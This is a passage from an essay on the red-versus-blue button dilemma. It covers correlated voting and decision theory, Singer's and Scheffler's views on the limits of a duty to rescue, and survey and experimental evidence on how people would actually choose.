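*C* is easy to overestimate. Two people may press blue for unrelated reasons, one after reading moral philosophy and the other because they like the colour. If the first changed to red, the second would still press blue, so from the first person's point of view the second belongs to *B*. A wide margin for blue in a poll is therefore no evidence that *C* is large.

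If *C* is small, correlation has a smaller effect. Suppose 1,000 people will choose as the voter does, and the voter thinks any blue share from 25 to 75 per cent is equally likely among the rest. If all 1,000 press blue, the chance that they decide the vote is about one in four million, a thousand times the chance for a single press. On average, they save 1,000 people. But red still wins about half the time, and then all 1,000 die, which adds 500 expected deaths. The expected gain is twice the expected loss, the same ratio as for a single impartial voter.

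Correlation makes the voter's own life matter less to the decision. With this forecast, a voter with a *w* of 5 who acts alone should press red. As one of 1,000 who choose alike, the same voter has an expected gain of 1,000 and an expected loss of 502 (half of 999 + 5), and should press blue. Correlation therefore pushes voters towards whatever an impartial person would do. If they expect 40 per cent blue, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the 1,000 would on average save about 540 people and lose about 980 by pressing blue, so they should still press red.

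The two models disagree for a voter who starts from the Jeffreys prior. By pressing blue, a group of 1,000 would save about 320 people on average and lose about 500, so the voter should press red. The Bayesian calculation favoured blue by hundreds of millions of lives. The voter's press changes the forecast for all of humanity in the Bayesian model, including the chance of a landslide, but in the fixed-group model it is no evidence about anyone outside the group. Someone who defends blue by appealing to correlation has to say which model they mean. A small group of similar thinkers is easier to believe in, but it supports pressing blue mainly for people who would do so if they were less attached to their own lives.

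### Evidence without influence

Causal theorists object to this approach, however large the correlation, because the voter's choice doesn't affect how the others vote. On their view, a voter who presses blue because red then has only an 18 per cent chance of winning is choosing based on what the vote indicates about the outcome rather than what it causes.

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, showed that people can be tempted to act in a way that is a sign of a good outcome but doesn't cause it. They had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water, exercise, and then put the forearm in the water again. They told some that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and told others that such people tolerate it worse. On the second trial, the students' tolerance changed in the direction they had been told went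 with a long and healthy life. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of graduate students' study notes, the cover story was that people have one of two types of heart. The time students kept an arm in the water couldn't change their type of heart, so they could only have been producing a good sign.

In their second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky gave 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters determine the margin in an election. In Wikisum's account, the students imagined supporting one of two parties with four million supporters each, in a country with four million independents. Under one theory, both parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates and the independents would decide the result. Under the other, the independents would split evenly, so the party that got more of its own supporters to the polls would win.

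One student's vote would have the same causal effect under both theories. Under the second theory, but not the first, the decision to vote would also be a sign that like-minded supporters were voting and that their party would therefore win. More students said they would vote after reading the second theory. Quattrone and Tversky called this mistake the voter's illusion.

Wikisum finds the voting experiment less persuasive than the cold-water experiment, because people may not do what they say they would do on a questionnaire. This criticism is fair and applies even more to the buttons, since voting takes at most an afternoon, while someone who pressed blue for real could die. Still, the experiment suggests that some people who press blue in online polls do so partly because they feel others will then press it too.

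Tversky returned to the subject with Eldar Shafir in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Many people in a prisoner's dilemma competed when they knew what the other player had chosen, whichever choice it was, but cooperated when they didn't know. This violates the sure-thing principle, under which someone who would choose the same act whatever the answer to a question should also choose it before learning the answer. The paper discusses "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could affect what has already happened, without really believing that it can.

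Few people who press blue would still do so if they knew that red was far ahead, and they would not need to if blue were far ahead. So, apart from the chance of a close vote, blue is attractive only because they don't know the result. An evidential theorist would accept this and say that ignorance matters because a voter's choice is evidence of the result until the result is known.

Neither experiment shows that the evidential answer is wrong for the robots. A person's heart type is settled before they think about the cold water, and thinking can't change it. The same reasoning produces both robots' choices, so each can much more naturally regard itself as settling what both will do. Functional decision theory, a more recent rival to both theories, builds on this difference. On this theory, an agent should choose as though it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that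 procedure runs, which favours silence for the robots and gives no reason to keep one's arm in the water. At the buttons, an agent would count only the people who decide by the same procedure, who are probably far fewer than those who press the same colour.

### Who the like-minded people are

If a voter has compared forecasts and worked out the chance of a tie, their choice is mainly evidence about other people who reason carefully. It is weaker evidence about toddlers, or about people who press a button after two seconds' thought, because the voter is not much like them. Many careful reasoners press red, some because they think it is the dominant choice and others because they don't trust a calculation that trades their life for a tiny chance.

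This makes it unclear what a careful voter learns by choosing blue. If 80 per cent of those who go through the same steps end up pressing red, the voter learns that they belong to the other 20 per cent, but may learn very little about how the 80 per cent would respond to a better argument. The Bayesian calculation hides this problem by treating the voter as a randomly chosen person.

Very few people would press blue *because* of evidential reasoning. If one voter in a thousand does, those eight million people can decide the vote only if everyone else brings blue to between 49.9 and 50 per cent. A voter who thinks any share from 25 to 75 per cent is equally likely would put the chance of this at 0.2 per cent, which is far from negligible with four billion lives at stake. But on the same forecast, the eight million have a 50 per cent chance of dying, and if the forecast was too hopeful, they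 would all share the blame for having persuaded each other to press blue.

### What a voter already knows

The philosopher Ellery Eells raised a different doubt, known as the tickle defence, in the early 1980s. Suppose that similar people choose alike because they feel a similar pull towards one option. A voter can notice that pull before acting on it. If they feel drawn to blue, they already have evidence that others feel drawn to it too, and pressing either button won't change that evidence.

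On this view, a voter should use their first inclination to improve their forecast and then reason causally. For example, an impartial voter might start from the Jeffreys prior and count that inclination as one random observation. If they lean towards blue, they give red an 18 per cent chance of winning, and pressing blue saves about a third of a life on average. Blue is then better for anyone with a *w* below 1.75, so the impartial voter should press blue. If they lean towards red, they give red an 82 per cent chance of winning. The expected saving is the same, but blue is better only for someone with a *w* below 0.39, so the impartial voter should press red.

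Causal reasoning about one's own inclinations doesn't always settle on one option like this. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) examines such reasoning in a version of Newcomb's problem where a predictor has filled a box according to what it expects the chooser to do, and the chooser can press a button to switch their tentative decision until time runs out. If their way of deciding is unstable, each tentative decision makes the other option look better, and they would keep pressing, at least until they noticed the pattern and began to think about where it would end. With the red and blue buttons, a first inclination toward one button can instead make that button look better, so two impartial people with the same starting belief can press different buttons without either making a mistake.

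The tickle defence works less well for the robots. A robot that has not finished reasoning doesn't yet know what it will decide, so it can't already have the evidence that its decision will provide. The same may be true of some voters, if they start with no inclination and decide by working through an argument. But many people find the answer obvious as soon as they read the question, so pressing the button gives them little new evidence.

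## How much risk a duty to save lives can demand

Suppose a voter thinks any blue share from 25 to 75 per cent is equally likely, so that pressing blue saves one life on average but carries a 50 per cent risk of the voter's own death. Pressing blue would then save more lives than it loses on average, but it might be morally permissible but not required. On more pessimistic forecasts, it could even be wrong.

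### Singer's principle of rescue

The best-known argument for a demanding duty to save lives comes from the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, describes someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. The passer-by ought to wade in, because muddy clothes hardly matter next to a child's death. Singer states the general principle in two strengths, which teaching notes from Pomona College call strong and moderate:

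- **Strong:** people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.
- **Moderate:** people ought to prevent something very bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant.

If a voter knew that their press would decide the vote, both versions would require them to press blue, because this would save about four billion people without harming the voter. For a voter who doesn't know this, a 50 per cent risk of death is plainly significant, so the moderate version doesn't require them to take it. Singer says the moderate version is enough for the argument about famine relief, so someone who accepts that argument can still press red.

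The strong version probably requires choosing blue. Singer takes it to mean that people should keep giving until another gift would cause them and their dependants as much suffering as it prevented. Giving up half a life to save a whole one is well short of that point. One could object that half a life is still "comparable" to a whole one, but then the strong version would require much less of people than Singer thinks.

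Both versions are about what people can prevent, but pressing blue will almost certainly prevent nothing. The principle must therefore account for probabilities before it can apply to the buttons. *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings* does this by calling a rescue easy when the rescuer's expected loss is small and the expected benefit is large. Pressing blue isn't an easy rescue, because the expected loss is half the voter's life.

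Singer also denies that people have less of a duty when millions of others could help. A passer-by can't leave the child in the pond because other people are standing around doing nothing. Likewise, a voter can't excuse pressing red by saying that billions of others were free to press blue. But the no-difference argument relies instead on the claim that the size of the crowd reduces what one press can achieve, whereas Singer assumes that each gift does some good.

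### How much extra weight a person may give their own life

Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, looks for a middle way between egoism and a duty always to bring about the best result. Scheffler's proposal is a permission to count one's own interests some number of times, *M*, as heavily as other people's. A person may then do as they like, unless another option would be better overall and would spare others more than *M* times what it cost that person. Applied to the buttons, a voter has a duty to press blue only if

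expected number of others saved > *M* × (chance that red wins)

This is the earlier rule for choosing a button, with *M* in place of the self-weight *w*. While *w* measures how much a person actually favours their own life, *M* measures how much they are permitted to favour it. A voter with a *w* of 5 prefers red on the forecast above, but is entitled to press it only if *M* is at least 2. A voter who expects 60 per cent blue, with a standard deviation of 3 points, is entitled to press red only if *M* is at least 60.

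Scheffler doesn't say how large *M* is, or whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never demand them, however much is at stake for others. If death is one of these, some risks of death may be too, but not all of them, since people risk their lives slightly whenever they drive to help a friend.

An example from Shelly Kagan suggests how large most people assume *M* to be. In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984), Kagan argues that ordinary morality limits the sacrifices it requires and observes, in a passage Scheffler quotes, that most people don't think they would have to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. Suppose someone would accept a one in 1,000 risk of death for that sum. The money is then worth a thousandth of their own life to them, so they may keep it rather than save the stranger only if *M* is at least 1,000. If *M* is that large, a voter would have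 no duty to press blue even if they expected blue to win by a wide margin.

Singer would conclude the opposite, that people are wrong about the $10,000 and *M* is small. The example can't show which of them is right. But someone who keeps the money without guilt will have trouble explaining why other people must press blue.

### When pressing blue might be wrong

A voter who expects 40 per cent of people to press blue, with a standard deviation of 5 points, would save about half a life on average by pressing blue and would almost certainly die. If people must always do what has the best expected results, this voter must press red. Scheffler's permission to fall short of the best result in order to avoid a sacrifice doesn't obviously allow this voter to press blue, because pressing red is no sacrifice for most people, though it might be for somebody whose whole life is built on never abandoning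 others.

Many people would judge this voter less harshly. Someone who gives up their life for a 50% chance of saving a stranger loses more than they can expect to save, but the life they give up is their own. That defence is weaker if other people depended on them.

### Heroes and ordinary rescuers

Philosophers call an act supererogatory if it is good but goes beyond duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), the idea comes from Catholic theology, and J. O. Urmson brought it into modern ethics in 1958 with examples such as a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. Kreuder suggests that choosing blue may be supererogatory too, since it risks more than the pair of shoes that Singer's passer-by could lose.

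The comparison with the soldier favours this view. If the grenade would have killed five others, the soldier gives up one life to save five, while the voter gives up, on average, half a life to save one. Anyone who thinks the soldier had no duty should think the same of the voter, who gives up more per life saved, unless the soldier is excused because death was nearly certain.

Archer's *Heroic Supererogation* describes a case closer to the voter's, in which a passer-by hears cries from a burning building and goes in at great risk. Suppose the passer-by would certainly save one person and has an even chance of dying. The numbers are then the same as the voter's, and hardly anyone would say that the passer-by has to go in. The two cases feel different because the passer-by who goes in saves someone, while a voter who presses blue almost certainly saves nobody, whether they live or die. If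 that difference matters, it makes a duty to press blue harder to defend than a duty to enter the building.

*The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue* argues that a strict duty of rescue arises when someone comes face to face with a person in danger. The cost to the rescuer must be significantly less than the harm to the victim, though according to the paper it is doubtful that the limit can be stated much more exactly. A voter alone in a room is not face to face with anyone in danger, so on this account they have no strict duty to press blue, though they may have a weaker humanitarian one. When several rescuers are present, they hold the duty as a group until a fair procedure divides it among them. If some then fail to do their share, the others may have reason to do more. Voters have no procedure for dividing the duty, and a voter can't press blue twice to make up for someone who presses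 red.

Public health measures can burden some people heavily while benefiting others far more. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014 and 2015, Sierra Leone quarantined a village of 1,000 people for three weeks after one woman died. In *Quarantine, isolation and the duty of easy rescue in public health*, Giubilini, Douglas and colleagues (2017) report that quarantined families in West Africa faced stigma, lost their livelihoods and may have run a greater risk of infection. Singer's strong principle would still require them to submit, because an epidemic is so much worse. Giubilini and colleagues don't think a duty of easy rescue can demand this much hardship. They want governments to reduce the hardship enough that submitting becomes a duty.

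The risk of pressing blue also falls when a blue victory looks likely. A voter who expects 60 per cent blue, with a standard deviation of 3 points, is like a swimmer with one chance in 40 of saving a stranger and one in 2,300 of drowning. Many people would think a good swimmer facing those odds should attempt the rescue. A duty to press blue is therefore easiest to defend for people who expect blue to win comfortably, although they can expect to do less good by pressing it.

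### People with dependants

Singer counts the suffering of a giver's dependants, as well as the giver's own, against giving. This matters a great deal for the buttons because death ends all the care a person gives. Suppose a single mother counts her own life as equal to one stranger's, but must weigh the harm her death would do to her two small children as heavily as two strangers' lives. If red has an even chance of winning, pressing blue gives her an expected loss of half of 3, or 1.5, against one expected life saved, so she should press red even though she isn't selfish.

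As with grief, counting every family equally would favour blue again, so the mother's reason for pressing red is that these children are hers to look after. Scheffler suggests that people who take on such obligations usually give up the right to put their own interests ahead of their dependants' interests. They may neglect the obligation for the general good, but not just to suit themselves. On that view, the mother may press blue if it really does save more lives, but not for glory. On stricter views of parenthood, she may not take a 50 per cent risk for strangers at all.

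Some people press blue to protect those they love. A participant in *Red button or blue button dilemma* loves many people, including children, who couldn't press red even if someone explained the logic, and refuses to "condemn them to death". But a single press protects them very little. Suppose a father thinks there is an even chance that his toddler pressed blue, and values her life as much as a million strangers' lives. His press saves her only if it decides the vote, which has a one in four billion chance of happening. The danger to her therefore adds only one eight-thousandth of a stranger's life to the expected benefit of pressing blue.

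### Whether blue-pressers brought it on themselves

If blue falls short and billions die, red-pressers can point out that everyone could have stayed safe by pressing red. The philosophers Tina Rulli and David Wendler argue in *The Duty to Take Rescue Precautions* that people who can reasonably avoid needing rescue ought to do so. Egli explains in *Risk and Rescue* that a hiker who prepares properly is less likely to get lost and draw rescuers away from other work. Rulli and Wendler apply their argument to uninsured Americans, whom clinicians have to treat in an emergency, and conclude that some of them have a duty to buy health insurance. Pressing red is easier than buying insurance or a decent map, so an adult who presses blue without a good reason seems to break the duty to avoid needing rescue.

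Rescuers can die because of risks other people take. *Factors Associated with Urban Risk-Taking Behaviour during 2018 Typhoon Mangkhut* mentions a Hong Kong fireman who fell to his death in 2017 while rescuing two hikers, and a 24-hour operation in which 160 firemen went to rescue two people stuck on a trail during a tropical storm. The careless person is sometimes legally responsible. CLIC, a Hong Kong legal information site, gives the example of someone who ignores warning signs, walks onto a frozen lake and falls through. That person may owe a duty of care to anyone who tries to pull them out. By analogy, a person who presses blue for fun could bear some blame for the deaths of people who press it to save that person.

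A blue-presser might answer that they never asked for help. Rulli and Wendler consider a similar objection, that people can waive their right to rescue and so escape the duty to take precautions. A waiver wouldn't achieve much here because nobody in the other rooms would hear of it. Also, a person who presses blue out of compassion can't exclude those who didn't want to be saved.

Even if people are to blame for being in danger, others may have to help them. *Responsibility and the Duty of Rescue* examines three ways in which a victim's responsibility might weaken this duty. It might reduce how much a rescuer has to sacrifice, make the duty give way more easily to other duties of justice, or stop third parties from enforcing it. The first matters most for the buttons. A passer-by may be required to ruin a suit to save a young man who swam past a warning sign, but not to risk drowning.

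Giving less weight to adults who knowingly pressed blue can change the calculation a lot. Suppose that a decisive press would save four billion people, including 200 million toddlers. If every life counts equally, the forecast at the start gives one expected life saved. If those adults count half as much, the figure drops to 0.525, and an impartial voter has almost no preference between the buttons. If they don't count at all, it drops to 0.05, and blue makes sense only for someone who values their own life at less than a tenth of a stranger's.

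Hardly anyone thinks that reckless people lose their claim to be saved. Doctors treat injured drunk drivers, and most adults who press blue are less reckless than drunk drivers. Many of them accepted the danger to help others, which seems a poor reason to value their lives less. But this defence assumes that somebody needed their help.

### Who needs saving in the first place

Many red-pressers argue that the case for pressing blue is circular. On their view, nobody is in danger until someone presses blue, and people press blue only to save others who have pressed it. This would make blue-pressers like a crowd jumping into a river one after another, each to save those who jumped before.

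The usual reply is that some people will press blue by mistake and need saving. These include toddlers and people who hit the wrong button or misunderstand the question. The toddlers' parents may then press blue to protect them, and friends may press it to protect the parents. A reader of *Red vs blue*, the 2026 story about the buttons, argues that if the buttons are physical, people are bound to press blue by accident, so everyone else should press it to protect them. The same reader would choose red if nobody could make a mistake.

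The reply removes the circularity, because any blue-presser can trace their reason back to people who did not knowingly choose the danger. But it doesn't show that joining those people is wise. If 200 million toddlers press blue and three billion adults join them, blue still falls short, and 3.2 billion people die. Three billion of those deaths result from the attempted rescue. A red-presser can therefore agree that the toddlers deserved saving and still say that the adults should not have joined them.

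If every voter is a lucid adult and nobody can press blue by accident, there is at first nobody who needs saving. But a false belief could still put someone in real danger. A woman who wrongly expects others to press blue might press it herself to save them. She is like a firefighter who runs into an empty house after hearing that a child was inside. His life is worth no less because the house was empty, and the rest of the crew would try to get him out.

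But the crew saw him go in, whereas a voter among lucid adults can only guess that others have made the woman's mistake. The voter has less reason to guess this if they all know that everyone understands the rules. If the voter still thinks a close vote is likely, the expected number of lives saved is the same as before, whatever led people to press blue. The circularity objection therefore does little to show that blue-pressers don't need saving. It is a stronger objection to a duty to save them, because in this version everyone in danger turned down a safe alternative that required no sacrifice, and the voter could die trying to save them.

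### The feud within a feud

Real people often fall somewhere between toddlers and lucid adults, as do the characters in *Red vs blue*. In its story, the reader is an elder of Clan Auran, which has long feuded with another clan. On the eve of the annual Day of Vengeance, a cousin reports that some of the clan's young idealists and embittered old people will march to war whatever anyone says. If they march alone, the enemy will kill them all. If more than half the clan marches, the enemy will flee and nobody will die.

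Those who march paint their spears blue, and those who stay home paint them red. The elder argues for red, saying that bringing more people along will only add needless deaths and that the effort would be better spent on persuading the angry ones to stay home. The cousin replies that it is too late for that, since most people have already decided. But the clan can count on love to bring more people. A young man will march, his brothers will march for his sake, and others will march for theirs. The cousin is going because a sister who lost her husband and child in the last raid is sure to go. The story ends with the elder facing a spear and two boxes of paint.

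The first marchers are much more responsible for their danger than toddlers are. They know they are going to war, and some of them want to wipe out the other clan. If the elder has to die for anyone, it seems unfair for him to die for them. The grieving sister's claim is harder to dismiss. She isn't a child and hasn't misread anything, but few people would think it enough to tell her brother or sister that her death would be her own fault.

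Marching also looks more like a duty in the story than pressing blue does, because the elder would be saving relatives, and a person may owe a nephew a risk that they don't owe a stranger. Until nightfall, the elder can also go round the houses and talk people out of it, which the voter can't do. Once that fails, the elder is in the same position as the voter, and the cousin's devotion to a sister is not evidence of whether enough others will march.

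### Harming and failing to help

Blue-pressers sometimes accuse red-pressers of killing people. The charge is serious because, as Scheffler explains, most non-consequentialists think that duties not to harm are stronger than duties to help, even when both are equally burdensome. For example, someone who has no duty to run into a fire to save a stranger is still not allowed to push a stranger into a fire to escape it.

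One way to tell harming from failing to help is to ask what would have happened if the person hadn't been there. For a decisive red press, the answer depends on whether the number of voters is odd or even.

| Voters in total | Others who press blue | If the voter stays away | If the voter presses red | If the voter presses blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 of 19 | Blue wins | Blue loses; 10 die | Blue wins |
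| 21 | 10 of 20 | Blue loses; 10 die | Blue loses; 10 die | Blue wins |

In the group of 20, the ten blue-pressers would have won 10 to 9 without the voter. If the voter presses red, the vote is tied 10 to 10, blue falls short of a majority, and ten people die who would otherwise have lived. By this test, the voter has harmed them. In the group of 21, the blue-pressers would have died even without the voter, so a voter who presses red has only failed to help them.

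This could change what a voter ought to do. Suppose that harm counts three times as heavily as failing to help, and that the voter may count their own life as equal to five strangers'. Under the forecast given at the start, the weighted risk of pressing blue is 2.5, while that of pressing red is 3 if the number of voters is even and 1 if it is odd. The voter should therefore press blue if the number is even and red if it is odd. But a duty to risk one's life should not depend on something that a single birth in another country that morning could change.

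The test is probably the wrong one to use, since the rules require everybody to vote. It seems more natural to say that whoever set up the vote kills the blue-pressers, and that a decisive red-presser fails to stop it. That is still a terrible failure if the voter knows their vote is decisive, because they could have prevented the deaths without sacrificing anything. If they don't know, they have declined to take a serious risk for a very small chance of helping, as people do when they stay out of dangerous rescues.

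Kagan objects to Scheffler's permission that if a person may keep $10,000 instead of saving a stranger, the same *M* would let them kill a rich uncle to inherit $10,000. Scheffler replies that killing usually brings fear, self-loathing and perhaps prison, so a person who gives up the inheritance loses much less than one who gives up money they already have. He also considers adding a ban on harming others for one's own ends, which might cover pressing red if that were a kind of harming. But a ban on every act with a tiny chance of killing someone would stop people from driving to work, so the ban would have to allow for how small the chance is.

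When one press isn't decisive, a person who presses red neither harms anyone nor withholds help that would have saved anyone. People who agree with Christopher Kutz that we are accountable for what we take part in may still see some complicity in pressing red. But a red-presser who learns that blue lost by a billion votes can truthfully say that nobody died because of their choice. If blue fell one vote short, none of the four billion red-pressers can say this, because each could have saved everyone by pressing blue. Yet they made the same choice with the same information in both cases, so it would be unfair to blame them more for the closer result.

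## What other people would do

Almost every argument for either button depends on a forecast of the vote. The number of other people who press blue affects how many lives a blue press can be expected to save, how strong a group-based reason is, and whether pressing blue is brave or foolhardy. Nobody has held this vote with lives at stake, so a forecast has to rest on hypothetical polls and on experiments in which people could lose a little money.

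### What people say they would press

The best survey is YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026). YouGov questioned 1,112 adult US citizens between 1 and 5 May and weighted their answers by age, race, education, past votes and several other traits. A random half read Tim Urban's question, and 64 per cent chose blue, 19 per cent chose red and 17 per cent were not sure. The other half read the same question with the blue button changed to yellow and the red button to purple, and 62 per cent chose yellow, 24 per cent chose purple and 14 per cent were not sure. Among people who picked a button, 77 per cent chose blue in the first half and 72 per cent chose yellow in the second.

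A real voter can't answer "not sure", but even if everyone who gave that answer had pressed the safe button, the cooperative button would still have won both times, with 64 and 62 per cent.

The viral polls were much larger. The next table combines YouGov's results with the vote counts from Know Your Meme. Its last column gives the share of blue-pressers (or yellow-pressers) who would have to switch for their side to lose.

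| Poll | People who picked a button | Share for blue or yellow | Share of these who would have to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, April 2023 | about 3,700 | 70% | 29% |
| Pill poll, August 2023 | 68,774 | 65% | 23% |
| Tim Urban, April 2026 | over 95,500 | 58% | 14% |
| YouGov, blue and red, May 2026 | about 470 | 77% | 35% |
| YouGov, yellow and purple, May 2026 | about 470 | 72% | 31% |

MrBeast's poll came out nearly the same as Urban's, according to Pirate Wires.

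The size of the online polls doesn't make them reliable, because the people in them selected themselves. They followed a particular account, or someone who shared its post, and cared enough to vote. Other audiences gave very different answers. The opening post in *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 14, 2023* reports that users of another forum, rdrama.net, answered the pill question 90 to 10 in favour of red. Voices of Winchester, a student newspaper, found 50.5 per cent for blue at its school. If 400 students had answered, that would be 202 to 198, and three students switching from blue to red would have made red the winner.

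Voters in the online polls could also influence each other, whereas someone in a private room would get no updates on the vote. A commenter in *Friday Fun Thread for May 1, 2026* points out that Urban replied to his own poll while it was open, writing that blue voters were "hanging on by a thread". The commenter thinks this may have pushed people towards blue.

YouGov's respondents are volunteers too, from a panel that people choose to join, but the weighting corrects for the most obvious ways they differ from other Americans. It can't make them representative of the rest of the world, and adult US citizens make up only about 3 per cent of humanity.

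### Colours and parties

Red and blue are the colours of the two main American parties. In the 2023 forum thread, one commenter asked someone to repeat the poll with the colours reversed, betting that 99 per cent of the result came from people confusing the buttons with political tribes. Someone replied that they expected the effect to be strongest among American progressives.

YouGov's second question came close to testing this, because it used yellow and purple, which belong to neither party. Support for the cooperative button was two percentage points lower overall, and five points lower among people who picked a button. With about 550 people in each half of the sample, differences this small could easily be chance. Party colours therefore don't explain why most people chose blue.

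The colours may have affected some groups. Among Democrats, 75 per cent chose blue and 73 per cent chose yellow, so the colour seems to have made little difference to them. Among Republicans, 49 per cent chose blue and 63 per cent chose yellow, perhaps because some avoided the other party's colour. But independents shifted just as far in the opposite direction, from 66 per cent for blue to 52 per cent for yellow, for no obvious reason. Each figure comes from about 150 to 200 people and could be off by ten points, so the shifts may be mostly noise.

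Other differences between groups are also smaller than they first appear. College graduates chose blue more often than people without a degree, by 74 per cent to 58, but only because people without a degree were more often unsure; 19 per cent of each group chose red. With yellow and purple buttons, 64 per cent of graduates and 61 per cent of people without a degree chose yellow, the cooperative button. Women chose blue more often than men, by 68 per cent to 59, but yellow by only 63 to 61. In every group for which YouGov published figures, more people chose the cooperative button than the safe one.

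### Wording

Changing the colours did not change the rest of the wording, which some red-pressers think leads people to choose blue. Urban's question follows the blue button with "everyone survives". It never says outright that blue-pressers may die, so readers must infer this from the statement that only red-pressers survive. Soave calls MrBeast's nearly identical phrasing highly suggestive, and suspects that fewer people would choose blue if the question said that they would die unless 51 per cent joined them.

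That is a guess, and the 2023 Reddit poll gives some reason to doubt it. The poll opened with the warning that if more than half of people pressed red, everybody who had pressed blue would die, yet 70 per cent chose blue. But the Reddit wording also made red-pressers seem responsible for the deaths, whereas Soave's makes blue-pressers seem responsible for their own. Who seems to be to blame may matter more than whether the question mentions death early.

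In one version, people step into a blender instead of pressing blue, which makes it very clear who is to blame. A Twitter user called Roko posted such a version in 2023, and a forum post that quotes it predicts that only a handful would step in, about as many as give absurd answers to any survey. *Sawtooth Problems* imagines a world in which 58 per cent step in, but it takes that figure from Urban's result for a different story, not from a poll about blenders. The figure would be lower if some people, like the essay's author, would press blue but stay out of the blender.

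In a milder version from the forum thread, survivors of a plane crash are floating in the sea, each wearing a life vest. If more than half turn their vests into a raft, it can hold everyone who has no vest, but if fewer do, those who gave up their vests drown. The poster thought this made it obvious that choosing blue was foolish, and was dismayed that so many people still defended it.

Wording can change choices about life and death. In the best-known example, from 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that the safe programme would "save" 200 people, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everybody. When told that 400 people would "die" under the same programme, only 22 per cent chose it.

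One explanation is that the two descriptions were incomplete. Someone who reads that 200 people will be saved may not be sure what happens to the other 400. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this on 1,697 people, 477 of whom chose between options that stated both the deaths and the survivors. The wording still made a difference. So even if a button question stated every consequence, people might answer it differently depending on the wording.

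In the button problem, unlike the disease problem, wording also matters because each voter has to consider how everyone else will react to it. If a blunter question put off one blue-presser in ten, others who foresaw this would expect fewer blue presses, and some of them would switch too. A vote of all humanity would also require translating the question into thousands of languages, and a translation with the words "you will die unless" might get far fewer blue presses than another.

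### A higher threshold

*Sawtooth Problems* also reports a poll by the writer and Twitter personality Aella in which blue needed 80 per cent of the vote and got 66.5 per cent. In a real vote of eight billion people, that result would have killed about 5.3 billion, whereas the smaller blue vote in Urban's poll would have saved everybody.

Blue did better in Aella's poll than in Urban's, which is odd. An 80 per cent majority is much harder to reach than a bare one, and just missing it would kill far more people, so people who thought about their chances should have been less willing to press blue. The two polls had different audiences, which may explain the whole difference. Many people may also answer without considering the threshold.

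People probably do consider how many blue presses are needed when that number is extreme. A commenter in the 2023 thread imagines that two blue presses are enough to save everyone, and thinks that even the most hardened red-presser would then see the case for blue. If a single red press killed every blue-presser, the commenter thinks that even the softest-hearted voter might be justified in choosing red. Someone else applies the no-difference argument to the two-press case, even though pressing blue there is almost harmless, and replies that others will surely supply the two presses, so there is still no need to press blue.

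The blue majority in YouGov's survey would not have reached 80 per cent either, at least among people who picked a button. If everyone who was unsure had picked blue, it would have got 81 per cent. If they had all picked yellow instead, it would have got 76 per cent.

### Whether people would do what they say

One commenter on the pill poll, quoted in the same thread, wrote that "cost-free signaling is a hell of a drug" and expected red to win if voters believed in the danger and felt it. On this view, people choose blue online because they like to look kind or to think of themselves as kind, and they would reconsider if their lives were at stake.

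Researchers have compared imagined and real moral choices, though never with stakes like these. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets showed students in Belgium two cages, one with five mice and the other with a single mouse. A machine was about to give the five a painful shock, and pressing a button would redirect it to the one. The students believed the shock was real, but no mice were shocked. Of the students facing the cages, 84 per cent pressed the button, while only 66 per cent of people who imagined the situation said they would. The students' earlier answers to a series of trolley problems didn't predict what they did with the mice.

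This is a reason not to trust polls, but it doesn't show that people behave worse than they say they would, since those who faced real mice were more willing to act for the greater number. However, neither choice required them to sacrifice anything, so the experiment can't show what people do when the right choice requires a sacrifice.

In *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall et al., 2012), participants could keep more money if they let another person receive stronger electric shocks. People who made the choice for real kept far more of the money than people who only imagined making it. In a second study, when the researchers gave people who were imagining the choice more detail about it, their answers moved closer to the real choices. A button poll that made respondents picture the room, the wait and the announcement of the result might likewise predict real choices better than a one-line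 question on a phone.

The buttons resemble the choice about shocks more than the choice about mice, because the voter could lose a great deal by cooperating. That is a good reason to expect fewer blue presses in a real vote than in a poll, but it is much harder to say how many fewer. In the Belgian experiment, imagined and real choices differed by 18 points. If danger lowered the blue share by that much, blue would still win with 59 per cent among YouGov's respondents who picked a button, but would lose with 40 per cent on Urban's result.

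Aella has come closest to running the vote with real stakes. According to Pirate Wires, she picked a tenth of the users of Glosso, her small social media site, and made them choose red or blue. If fewer than half chose blue, those who did would permanently lose their accounts. The results were the same as in the polls without stakes. So a majority can still choose blue when there is a real penalty, at least among people who know they belong to the same small community. But losing an account is an annoyance, and someone who would risk their account for strangers may well not risk their life.

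### Groups that can lose their money

Public goods experiments give more careful evidence about what people do when an effort can fail. The 1986 experiments by Dawes, Orbell and colleagues are especially relevant because one of their games has almost the same structure as the button choice.

Seven strangers each received five dollars and decided privately whether to give it up. If enough of them did, everybody in the group received ten dollars. In the ordinary version, people who kept their money ended up with fifteen dollars if enough others gave and five if they didn't, so both greed and fear discouraged giving. A second version removed the fear of a wasted gift by returning contributors' money if the group fell short. A third version removed the temptation to free-ride by taking the five dollars from people who hadn't contributed if the group succeeded, so that everyone finished with ten.

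The third version had these payoffs:

| What the others do | Contribute | Keep the money |
|---|---|---|
| Fall short even with one more | $0 | $5 |
| Are one contribution short | $10 | $5 |
| Already give enough | $10 | $10 |

The top and bottom rows have the same pattern as the button game. Keeping the money is safer if the group fails and makes no difference if it succeeds anyway. In the first experiment, about half of the participants contributed in the ordinary version and about six in ten with the money-back guarantee. When the only remaining reason to keep the money was fear that the group would fail, nearly nine in ten contributed. A second experiment had a similar result.

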